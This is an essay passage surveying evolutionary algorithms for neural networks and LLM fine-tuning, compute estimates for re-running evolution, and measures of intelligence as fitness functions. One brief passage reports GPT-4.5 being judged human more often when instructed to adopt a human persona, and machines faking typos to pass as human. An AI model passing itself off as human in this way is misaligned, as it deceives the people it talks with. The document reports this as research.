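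Learning language from scratch is a harder test. For this, Sarkar and colleagues reduced the computation needed for large populations by multiplying a random column by a random row to make the noise for each weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that, under a simplified model, this adds only 0.098 per cent to the sampling variance at that width.

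Sarkar and colleagues evolved a small network, six layers deep and 256 units wide, to predict text one character at a time. With a population of 1,048,576, it reached 3.40 bits per byte, where lower is better. A Transformer, the usual design for language models, with the same depth, width and batch size reached 3.58 when trained by backpropagation. The evolved network took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The comparison also favors evolution because the Transformer learned by plain gradient descent, which usually works much less well for Transformers than the adaptive methods most laboratories use. In *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (2026), training from scores alone stalled early on a budget that was enough for AdamW, one of those adaptive methods.

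A larger population also doesn't always help when computing time is fixed. Chaubard and colleagues trained a network of about 8.4 million weights for 150 GPU-hours, and its error was 2.00 with 64 perturbations per step, 2.11 with 256 and 2.00 with 1,024. These errors are in nats per byte, a different unit from the earlier figures, and were measured on different text. Using more perturbations made each step more accurate but left time for fewer steps. Splitting the model into two smaller networks, each with its own part of the text and its own score, lowered the error to 1.76. Changes to one network then no longer added noise to the other's score.

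### Growing the network

A fixed layout requires someone to guess how many units the task needs. Evolving the layout avoids the guess but makes crossover difficult. Suppose one network's middle layer has units A, B and C, and another's has the same units in the order C, B, A. The two networks behave identically because the order of the units does not affect the output. But crossing them after the first unit produces A, B, A and C, B, C, so each child has two copies of one unit and has lost another.

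Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen solved this with NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), published in 2002. Each gene describes one connection and records the units it joins, its weight, whether it is switched on, and an innovation number. When a mutation creates a new connection, the algorithm gives its gene the next number in a running count, and all descendants of that gene keep the number. Two genes with the same number therefore descend from the same original connection, wherever they sit in the genotype.

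Crossover lines up the parents' genes by number. If the fitter parent has genes 1, 2, 3 and 5 and the other has 1, 2, 3 and 4, the child takes each of the first three from either parent at random. It also takes gene 5 from the fitter parent, but does not inherit gene 4. NEAT can do this without analyzing what either network does.

NEAT starts with minimal networks, in which inputs connect directly to outputs. Mutations then add connections or insert a new unit into an existing one. A new unit often lowers a network's score until its weights are tuned, and ordinary selection would remove the network before then. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species, so that each network competes mainly within its own species.

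Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on the task of balancing two upright poles on a cart by moving it left and right. In the harder version, the network does not receive the speeds of the cart and poles, so it needs some form of memory. NEAT took an average of 33,184 evaluations on this version, compared with 169,466 for a method that evolved the weights of fixed layouts and 840,000 for an earlier method that also evolved structure. They also tested NEAT on the easier version with its parts removed one at a time.

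| Version of NEAT | Average evaluations | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3,600 | 0% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Random starting layouts | 23,033 | 5% |
| No species | 25,600 | 25% |
| No growth | 30,239 | 80% |

Crossover helped, but starting with small networks and protecting new structure helped much more. These networks were tiny, however. Because each connection has its own gene, the genotype grows as fast as the network, which is manageable for a cart controller but awkward for a network with billions of connections.

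### Evolving the learner

An evolved weight fixes what a network does from the start of its life. Evolving a learning rule instead comes closer to Turing's child machine. (Learning during a lifetime can also make the evolutionary search itself easier, a matter for a later section.)

Elias Najarro and Sebastian Risi tried a simple form of this in 2020. Their genotype gave each connection a small formula for changing its weight according to the activity of the two units it joins. The weights started at random in every lifetime. With evolved formulas, a simulated four-legged robot developed weights that produced a working gait in fewer than 100 time steps, with no reward signal during that time. It could also adapt to leg damage that had not occurred during evolution.

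In *AutoML-Zero*, also from 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google evolved the whole learning algorithm. Each candidate is a program with three parts. Setup prepares the memory, Predict turns an input into an answer, and Learn uses the correct answer to update the memory. The parts consist of basic mathematical operations, such as adding numbers, multiplying matrices and drawing random values. Every program in the first population is empty. Mutation can insert or delete an instruction, change what an instruction acts on, or rewrite a whole part at random.

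To score a program, the computer runs Setup, trains the program on labelled examples and measures how well it predicts new ones. The tasks are deliberately small, such as telling two kinds of object apart in shrunken photographs. At each step the algorithm draws a few programs at random, mutates a copy of the best one, and deletes the oldest program in the population.

The search rediscovered some standard methods. Early programs fitted a linear model by gradient descent, and later ones trained a two-layer neural network with backpropagation. Refinements included adding noise to the inputs and averaging the weights during training. On pairs of image classes that the search had not used, the best evolved algorithm was 84.1 per cent accurate, compared with 82.2 per cent for a standard two-layer network and 77.7 per cent for a linear classifier.

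AutoML-Zero is fairly good evidence that blind variation can find a learning method that works on new tasks, though only within one narrow family of tasks. It needed many trials, since acceptable programs could be as rare as one in 10^12 even for simple problems. Its designers chose the instructions and the three-part form, and the programs had no loops, which put large modern networks practically out of reach. Within these limits, the best method the search found for setting weights used the gradient. Language models can now propose far better edits to a program than random mutation does, which changes how practical such searches are. A separate section covers this.

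### Starting from a trained model

Starting from an existing model takes far less computation. Takuya Akiba and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI evolved recipes for merging the weights of several language models into one. They took a Japanese model and two mathematical ones, all descended from the same base model, and evolved the proportions in which to mix them at each layer. The three parents solved 9.6, 18.4 and 30.0 per cent of a set of Japanese arithmetic problems, and the best weight mixture solved 52.0 per cent. This kind of crossover is possible because the models' shared ancestry keeps corresponding units in the same places, much as NEAT's innovation numbers do.

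In *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, Kruijssen (2026) proposes keeping mutated copies of a trained model in case its environment changes. Mutations make the average copy worse, and they only do harm if the environment stays the same. After a change, however, one copy may happen to suit the new conditions better than the original. In tests with simple linear models and artificial data, the mutated group contained the best model after about 80 per cent of the changes.

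Most recent work goes into fine-tuning, which means adjusting a trained language model for a particular task. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to apply an evolution strategy to all the weights of models with billions of them. Their task, Countdown, asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. For instance, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950 from the numbers 100, 50, 6 and 3. They compared the evolution strategy with two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and uses backpropagation to make the better answers more likely. All the methods scored the same total number of answers. The results for four of the seven models, in per cent correct, were:

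| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO (better of two settings) | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The population was only 30. Qiu and colleagues say earlier work on much smaller networks used populations of 10,000 or more, but Sarkar and colleagues report that Salimans and colleagues used at most 1,440.

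Other comparisons are less favourable. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, trained models on mathematical problems with the evolution strategy and with GRPO, using equal amounts of computation. In their harder setting, a model with 1.5 billion weights averaged 47.7 per cent on four mathematics tests before training, 49.9 after the evolution strategy and 52.9 after GRPO. When a problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts was correct, the evolution strategy did better than GRPO, raising the average from 77.4 to 78.9, compared with 78.0 for GRPO. In an easier setting, a 7-billion-weight model's average on single answers fell from 60.1 to 59.6 under the evolution strategy. Sarkar and colleagues found performance similar to GRPO's on Qwen models. Evolution strategies can match gradient-based fine-tuning, and sometimes beat it, but the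 large lead on Countdown seems atypical.

It is surprising that evolution strategies work with only 30 copies. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, use a simplified model with d weights and N copies. In it, each update moves the weights a distance α along the gradient and about α√((d − 1) / N) in unrelated directions. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the unrelated movement is about 15,000 times as long as the movement along the gradient. Most of it probably does little, because many directions barely affect the score. Ba and colleagues found that evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, yet undoing most of the smaller changes left performance on the target task broadly the same.

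Dailey and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles, scoring 30 copies on 800 puzzles in each of 500 rounds, or 12 million answers in all. Partway through, nearly every copy scored below its parent, but the parent kept improving. In so many dimensions, all random changes of a given σ have almost the same length, so they do about the same damage, and the remaining differences in score show which directions are better. Each round moved the parent by a weighted average of all the changes, which makes this use of an evolution strategy closer to gradient ascent than to breeding. An algorithm that kept only the highest scorer would have kept the parent and stopped improving. Taking a small step towards the best of the 30 copies did make progress, but less than the weighted average did.

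The starting model matters more than the search method. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to pretrained Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and found that larger models had a larger share of changes that improved performance on a given task. They then tried 5,000 random changes to a model, kept the 50 best versions and combined their answers by vote. This mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and an evolution strategy for the same training computation, though answering took 50 times as much computation. The same effect appeared in small networks that predicted curves, but only if the networks had first trained on several kinds of curve. Small random changes to an untrained network did almost nothing.

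Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, dispute the idea that the noise uncovers hidden specialists. They left the weights alone and gave each copy a fixed random preference for some output tokens (words or pieces of words) over others, then applied the same selection and voting. This raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, while random changes to the weights reached 74.7 per cent with the same number of tries. Much of the gain may therefore come from voting on varied answers. Under either explanation, the model already had most of the ability it needed.

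None of the systems that evolved from scratch was general. Each played a single game, balanced a cart, told pairs of images apart or predicted text rather poorly. The fine-tuned and merged models can do much more, but that breadth comes from pretraining by backpropagation on enormous amounts of text, and evolution may reduce it. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models lose earlier abilities as evolutionary fine-tuning continues. Ba and colleagues attribute that result to overfitting on a small training set, and in their own tests abilities outside the training task mostly survived. They still expect the outcome to vary between tasks, particularly when a model is fine-tuned repeatedly.

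## The argument that evolution could be repeated on a computer

Everything in the previous section that evolved from scratch was narrow, perhaps because the searches were too small. Natural evolution was a far larger search, and a fast enough computer might be able to repeat it. The roboticist Hans Moravec was making a similar argument by 1976. He compared evolved minds to birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without a miracle. The second is that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

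### Two arguments from evolution

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that this reasoning contains two different arguments. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is about repeating the search itself, and it has three premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
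3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to apply as much selection as our evolutionary past did, and to do it on a human timescale.

If all three are true, people will before long be able to evolve human-level intelligence on a computer.

In the "non-hard" scenario, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and most planets with life end up with intelligent life. In the "hard" scenario, workable designs for intelligence are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and intelligent life evolves on only, say, one in 10^1000 planets with life.

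The argument from problem difficulty keeps the first two premises but replaces the one about computers with the premise that if human intelligence was non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers, who may use any method they like. Another premise is that engineers will probably eventually do anything that is not extremely difficult.

The inference from what evolution achieved to what engineers can achieve needs its own support. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, treats evolution's success as an upper limit on how difficult a problem is. Engineers may do much better than this limit because they have theory and foresight. Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission were all easier for people than for evolution. But evolution had far larger populations and far more time, and the engineers' advantage varies from problem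 to problem. The argument also risks becoming irrelevant, because anyone confident enough in the cleverness of AI researchers can expect them to succeed even at problems that blind evolution would almost never solve, in which case it hardly matters what evolution did.

### How much computing evolution would take

The premise about computers is easier to test because testing it only requires arithmetic. Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than animals because scoring takes up most of the computing time, and scoring an artificial mind probably means running its brain while it develops, learns and acts.

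About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. This is a generous estimate, since many smaller insects have only a few thousand neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiply it by ten to account for all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans add almost nothing to the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, with under 10^18 neurons between them.

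Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer has to run 10^9 times faster than life, so each second it must simulate one second of activity in 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 neurons. The computing rate required depends on how detailed the simulation of each neuron needs to be. The last column multiplies that rate by the 3.2 × 10^7 seconds in a year.

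| Model of the neuron | Operations per neuron per second | Operations per second needed | Total over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 1 billion to 10 billion | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

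Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The upper end agrees with their inputs, but the lower end seems to be a mistake, because it would give each neuron only one operation every 17 minutes. Their least demanding models need 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the very simple neuron, which reduces 1,000 operations per second to between 1 and 10 and gives a lower end of 10^34. Dividing by 1,000 twice would produce the printed figure. The correction makes the premise 1,000 times harder to satisfy at the optimistic end, though the range still covers ten orders of magnitude.

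A later estimate, from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of advanced AI, Bio Anchors, is close to the bottom of the corrected range. The forecast used several biological quantities as guesses at the computation that such an AI would need. One was the "evolution anchor", the computation in all animal nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, gives Cotra's figure as 10^41 operations. Nematodes, which are tiny worms, account for almost all of it. About 10^21 of them, at 10,000 operations per second each, perform 10^25 operations per second, over roughly 10^16 seconds of evolution.

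The agreement is partly luck. Shulman and Bostrom's lowest estimate is also 10^25 operations per second of evolutionary time, but they count only one operation per second for each insect neuron. A nematode has about 300 neurons, so Cotra's figure works out to about 30 operations per second for each neuron. Using that rate for Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons would raise their total to about 10^43 operations.

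Ahuja and Schmidt also tried to set an upper limit on the total, based on the energy Earth receives from the Sun. They calculated that this energy would power 6 × 10^40 operations at the efficiency of a human brain, or 2 × 10^40 at that of a whole human body. Both figures are below Cotra's, but they look much too low for an upper limit. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, or some 3 × 10^33 joules over 600 million years. Getting 6 × 10^40 operations from that energy implies about 20 million operations per joule. At that rate, a 20-watt brain would perform 400 million operations per second, whereas common estimates are around 10^15. A limit based on all the sunlight should be several orders of magnitude higher, and would rule out very little.

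### The computers of 2026

Shulman and Bostrom compared their range with the speed of Japan's K computer, then the fastest in the world, at 10^16 operations per second. In June 2026 the fastest machine in the TOP500 ranking (2026) was LineShine, in Shenzhen, at 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second. This increase is close to the growth rate Shulman and Bostrom assumed, a factor of ten every 6.7 years.

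AI data centres are much faster, partly because they use less precise arithmetic. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. It has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. By Epoch AI's method, each H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, so the centre could perform about 3 × 10^21 per second. At one operation per neuron per second, it would need three trillion years to repeat the evolution of nervous systems. All the AI chips sold worldwide up to the end of 2025, equivalent to 20.2 million H100s, could perform about 10^30 operations in a year, which is less than a billionth of even Cotra's figure.

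According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for the language model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The smallest total in the table is about 600 trillion times as large, and the largest is about 10^25 times as large.

The computation used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, they would reach the lowest total in about 21 years and the highest in about 36. Growth almost certainly can't continue at that rate for so long, because most of it comes from spending, which has risen 3.5-fold a year. Another 21 years of that would multiply the cost of a training run by more than a hundred billion. Chip performance per dollar has improved by a factor of only 1.49 a year, and with that improvement alone, reaching the lowest total would take about 85 years.

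### How much could an experimenter save?

An experimenter would not want to copy all of natural evolution, because so much of it had nothing to do with intelligence. The estimate already leaves out a great deal. The world contains about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single-celled organisms, compared with 10^19 insects, and molecular evolution may have accounted for a large part of all selection. Computers run on electricity, so an experimenter would not need to evolve metabolism.

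She can also start from designed parts, such as reliable memory and exact arithmetic, as the *AutoML-Zero* search did. But Eric Baum, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, argues that some of evolution's early work matters to AI, because the genome's organisation is itself a valuable way of representing designs. If he is right, an experimenter who skips that work has to devise a good encoding herself, and the previous section showed how much depends on it.

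The remaining savings in computation come from selecting better. Natural selection favours intelligence only when it helps an animal leave more offspring. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and a short-lived animal has little time to benefit from learning. Much selection acts on unrelated traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck in a local optimum that a person would notice and avoid. An experimenter could select for intelligence alone, with tests that get gradually harder, as Shane Legg has proposed. She could also keep the tests short, since finding out whether an animal is clever should take far less computation than simulating every neuron for its whole life.

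Shulman and Bostrom think that these savings would remove many orders of magnitude, but they don't know how many, writing that it "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". The premise depends on which it is. Reducing the totals in the table to the size of the largest known training run would require a saving of between 15 and 25 orders of magnitude, so 25 would be enough for all of the neuron models, but 5 or 10 would not be enough for any of them.

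The table's estimate covers the computation needed to simulate brains, but omits the large amount needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which natural evolution did not have to simulate. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that Cotra's estimate has the same gap and that the error could be many orders of magnitude.

A reply in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the post tried to work out whether a simulated world would fit within the existing computing estimate. If simulating the brains takes 10^25 operations per simulated second, another 4 × 10^24 for the environment makes no real difference to the total. Spread over Earth's surface of 5 × 10^14 square metres, that would give each plot of ten metres by ten nearly 10^12 operations per second, about as much as a good graphics card. This seems like plenty for a person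 walking across a field, but each of the 10^21 nematodes would get only a few thousand. Giving each worm the equivalent of a modest graphics card would add about seven orders of magnitude. Sempere also doubted that the world would divide so neatly, because animals move between plots and the boundaries need simulating too.

The main question is how rich the environment has to be. Shulman and Bostrom expect an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning to work better than a copy of nature. Programs that play simple games or prove theorems need almost no environment. But if evolving intelligence required accurate molecular physics, no computer would ever be big enough. Using robots in the real world would avoid the simulation, but they would have to live in real time, and repeating the important stages might take them millions of years. Ahuja and Schmidt originally set out to quantify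 Sempere's objection, but gave up because they made little progress.

### Was human intelligence hard to evolve?

All these figures assume that one run of evolution would be enough. If intelligence appears on only one living planet in a million, the experimenter should expect to need a million runs, which adds six orders of magnitude to the computation required. If it appears on only one in 10^1000, the project is hopeless.

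Intelligence evolved on Earth, the only planet we have been able to check, but this doesn't show that it is easy to evolve. Shulman explains why by comparing intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins have sonar, so it is probably not extremely hard to evolve. If it were, we would not expect to find it here. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because only intelligent creatures can ask how hard intelligence is to evolve, and they will always find that it evolved on their own planet, however hard it was. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

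There is no agreement on how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a story. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows these rules. You are one of these people, and you find that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

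Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, in this case everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, the chance was 1 in 100. Learning that you are in one of those rooms therefore raises the probability of heads to 100/101.

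Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. You multiply the ordinary probability of each possibility by the number of people who would be in your position. Before you see your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because it puts a thousand people in your position instead of ten. Once you see that your room is one of the first ten, the two are equally likely, because those rooms hold ten people either way.

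SIA strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. If intelligence is not hard to evolve, there are 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as there would be in the hard scenario, and the odds shift by that factor. Even if the biological evidence favoured the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one, that scenario would still be all but impossible under SIA. SIA does count somewhat against the very easiest scenarios, because if intelligence usually arose quickly and everywhere, fewer observers would live on an old planet and see no sign of aliens, as we do.

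Many people are suspicious of SIA because it leads to such a strong conclusion about biology with almost no biological evidence. It also has other odd consequences. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must end up certain of it.

Under SSA, our existence is no evidence either way if the group is all evolved civilisations, because in both scenarios every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. The answer then has to come from facts that the selection effect does not guarantee.

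### Octopuses and crows

Clever animals in other lineages are evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because the selection effect guarantees only that one lineage on our planet became intelligent. When separate lineages evolve the same ability independently, biologists call it convergent evolution.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, had an extremely simple nervous system. Earthworms also descend from it, but octopuses evolved large central nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. The line that led to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some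 sense of number.

These cases count against the idea that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to memory, learning and tool use. Shulman sees three possibilities that they leave open:

- Human-level intelligence really is fairly easy to evolve from such beginnings.
- The difficult step lies between crows or chimpanzees and humans.
- The wormlike ancestor happened to have an unusually good design for a nervous system, which all its descendants inherited.

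The absence of other animals at our level may not be good evidence for the second possibility, because the first species to get there might well prevent the others. Humans have caused mass extinctions, all other hominids are gone, and a second technological species would find its niche already occupied. So even if human-level intelligence were easy to evolve, most civilisations might find themselves alone on their planet.

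The third possibility is harder to dismiss. The eyes of flies, octopuses and people all use the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which their common ancestor already had, even though the eyes are built so differently that they look like a textbook case of convergence. Nervous systems could also depend on a lucky development in a common ancestor. Separate lineages could share later accidents too. If the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs opened the way for bigger brains in both birds and mammals, then crows and humans are not fully independent evidence.

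A crow's brain may also work by methods that do not scale up to human ability. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, which beat people at chess but were no use for anything else. The octopus and the crow make the hard scenario less likely, but they provide little evidence about the last step to human-level intelligence, the step that matters most to anyone who wants to reach it.

### What the timing shows

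When humans appeared is also evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and should remain habitable for roughly another billion, so humans arrived about four fifths of the way through that period. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that this late arrival suggests intelligence is hard to evolve. Nobody knows how long it typically takes, but there is no particular reason for that time to match the lifetime of a star, so it is probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a young planet. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, and that most Earth-like planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

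The timing also limits how many lucky breaks there can have been. Suppose evolution had to get through n "hard steps" in order, each so improbable that it would on average take longer than the planet's habitable period. The chance of finishing all n within a time t is then proportional to t^n. So among planets that finish within the habitable period T, a fraction (t/T)^n have done so by time t. With t/T at 0.8, the fraction is:

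| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth did |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |

Seven hard steps in evolutionary history would be slightly surprising, and twenty would be very surprising. Hundreds are practically ruled out, so luck cannot have sped up evolution throughout. Between a few improbable events, evolution must have proceeded by ordinary selection.

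We cannot tell from the dates how hard each step was. The economist Robin Hanson gives the example of someone who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, when the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The attempt nearly always fails. In the rare successes, the three hardest locks take about the same time, because none of them could have taken longer than the hour. Likewise, a hard step in evolution could take an average of ten billion years or a trillion, and the fossil record would look much the same.

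Since hard steps tend to be spread out, it is unlikely that more than one occurred in the 6 million years since our line separated from the chimpanzees'. Many of the most likely candidates came early, such as the origin of life or of multicellular organisms, and a programmer can skip those. This is fairly encouraging for both arguments from evolution. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge one remaining gap. Suppose that nervous systems appear quickly on most planets, but that whichever design comes first takes over, and few designs can be extended to human level. Most planets would then reach a dead end early, and the timing of evolution on the planets that avoided it would not show that this had happened elsewhere.

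Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the premise that intelligence is not hard to evolve, but does not refute it. SIA supports the premise strongly, and SSA perhaps moderately. They are more doubtful about the computing premise, and therefore about the argument from evolutionary algorithms as a whole.

### What gradient training has changed

Since 2012, engineers have built very capable AI systems without repeating evolution, mainly by training neural networks with gradients. Their success supports the conclusion of the argument from problem difficulty, but it is weaker evidence for the reasoning behind it. Engineers do not search as evolution does, so they might have succeeded even if evolution had been extremely lucky.

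Evolution's total computation was also a poor guide to what engineers would need. Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, whereas Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, gives the current range of expectations as the late 2020s to the 2040s. The post attributes the gap mainly to algorithmic progress, which has made each operation about three times as useful every year, while Cotra had assumed an improvement of about 30 per cent. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* criticises the forecast more strongly, arguing that estimating the computation needed was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The evolution anchor has not failed if it is treated as a loose upper bound, because a method that needs less computation does not refute such a bound, though it does make it less interesting.

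Gradient training provides a new kind of evidence for the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve. Our existence guarantees that evolution worked at least once, but it did not guarantee that training a neural network would work, so the selection effect does not spoil this evidence as it does the evidence of our own origin. Several companies have trained capable models many times, so workable designs for intelligence cannot be as rare as the hard scenario supposes. This does not settle whether blind mutation can find them. A gradient gives a direction for every weight at once, and a good design that is easy to reach by following gradients could still be very hard to reach through small random changes, each of which has to keep an animal alive.

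The models also had help that no animal lineage had. They learned mostly by predicting the next word of text that people had written, so they started with the products of an intelligence that had already evolved. The figure of 5 × 10^26 operations for the largest known training run does not include the evolution that produced those people.

The computing premise remains untested because nobody has run an evolutionary search anywhere near the required size. Gradient training shows that producing intelligence can take far less computation than natural evolution used, but this efficiency does not automatically carry over to evolutionary algorithms. For example, the small language model that Sarkar and colleagues evolved from scratch needed far more computation than the one they trained by backpropagation. An evolutionary search without human text would need the reductions in computation that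 Shulman and Bostrom hoped for, and several of those depend on selecting for intelligence directly, which requires a way to measure it.

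## Measures of intelligence as fitness functions

A good measure of intelligence would let an experimenter select for intelligence itself, which nature never did. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) describes a way to do this. The experimenter would start with trivial problems in pattern recognition and interaction, and add harder ones as the agents learned to solve these. She would keep checking that the agents could still solve the earlier problems, so that their abilities stayed general. Legg expected this to produce intelligent agents far faster than natural selection did.

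The plan depends on the quality of the measure. Legg wrote that a smooth, reliable fitness function that generally points in the right direction can make even a problem with very many dimensions relatively easy, while an unreliable or deceptive one can make a seemingly simple problem practically unsolvable. He had universal intelligence in mind as the measure, but conceded that how well it would work for evolving general intelligence was "currently unknown".

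To serve as a fitness function, a measure of intelligence should meet five requirements:

- It can be computed.
- It is cheap enough to apply to perhaps a million candidates, which is only 1,000 generations of 1,000.
- It separates agents that differ slightly, even when all of them are very weak.
- It covers tasks that are unfamiliar to the agents.
- It is hard to satisfy by means other than intelligence.

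An ordinary IQ test fails the last two. Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that IQ tests rely on the assumption that the subject is not just a collection of special-purpose programs for answering common IQ questions. This assumption is safe for a person, or even an ape. But a computer could combine separate programs for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies, get a respectable score, and be nearly useless at anything else.

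### Imitating people

The Turing test covers unfamiliar tasks fairly well, because the interrogator can bring up any subject. It does badly on the other requirements. It needs human judges, and their verdicts vary. Legg and Hutter mention a human who failed the test. One judge explained that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Five minutes of conversation with each of a million candidates would take about 42 working years. The test also gives only a pass or a fail, and every candidate in the early generations would fail, so selection could not favour the better ones.

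A machine can also improve its chances of being taken for human without becoming more intelligent, for instance by making typing errors or pretending to be slow at arithmetic. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had interrogators talk to a person and a machine for five minutes and then decide which was which. The interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a human persona, but took the same model for the human only 36 per cent of the time without that instruction.

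Mahoney proposed replacing the conversation with text compression, which fixes several of these faults. The better a program predicts the next character, the fewer bits it needs to store a text, so the size of the compressed file measures how well it predicts. A computer can do the scoring, and the test can rank even very weak programs. For example, a program that uses only the fact that *e* is more common than *q* scores better than one that treats all letters as equally likely.

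Legg and Hutter doubted in 2007 that a powerful compressor would easily translate into a general-purpose AI. Language models have weakened that objection, because most of their training consists of predicting text and they can now do many other things. But these models learned by following gradients, and the text predictor that Sarkar and colleagues evolved from scratch remained poor. Text compression also tests only what people have written down. A young child knows a lot about how to interact with the world, but little of it would help compress an encyclopedia.

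### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that did not depend on human language or culture. They collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, and summed them up as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which could be anything from a coin-guessing game to a simulated world. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. The sum runs over every such environment that a computer could simulate, and the result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

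K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The weights must be unequal, because infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but an IQ test would mark that answer wrong. Weighting environments by simplicity rewards agents that, on average, guess in line with Occam's razor.

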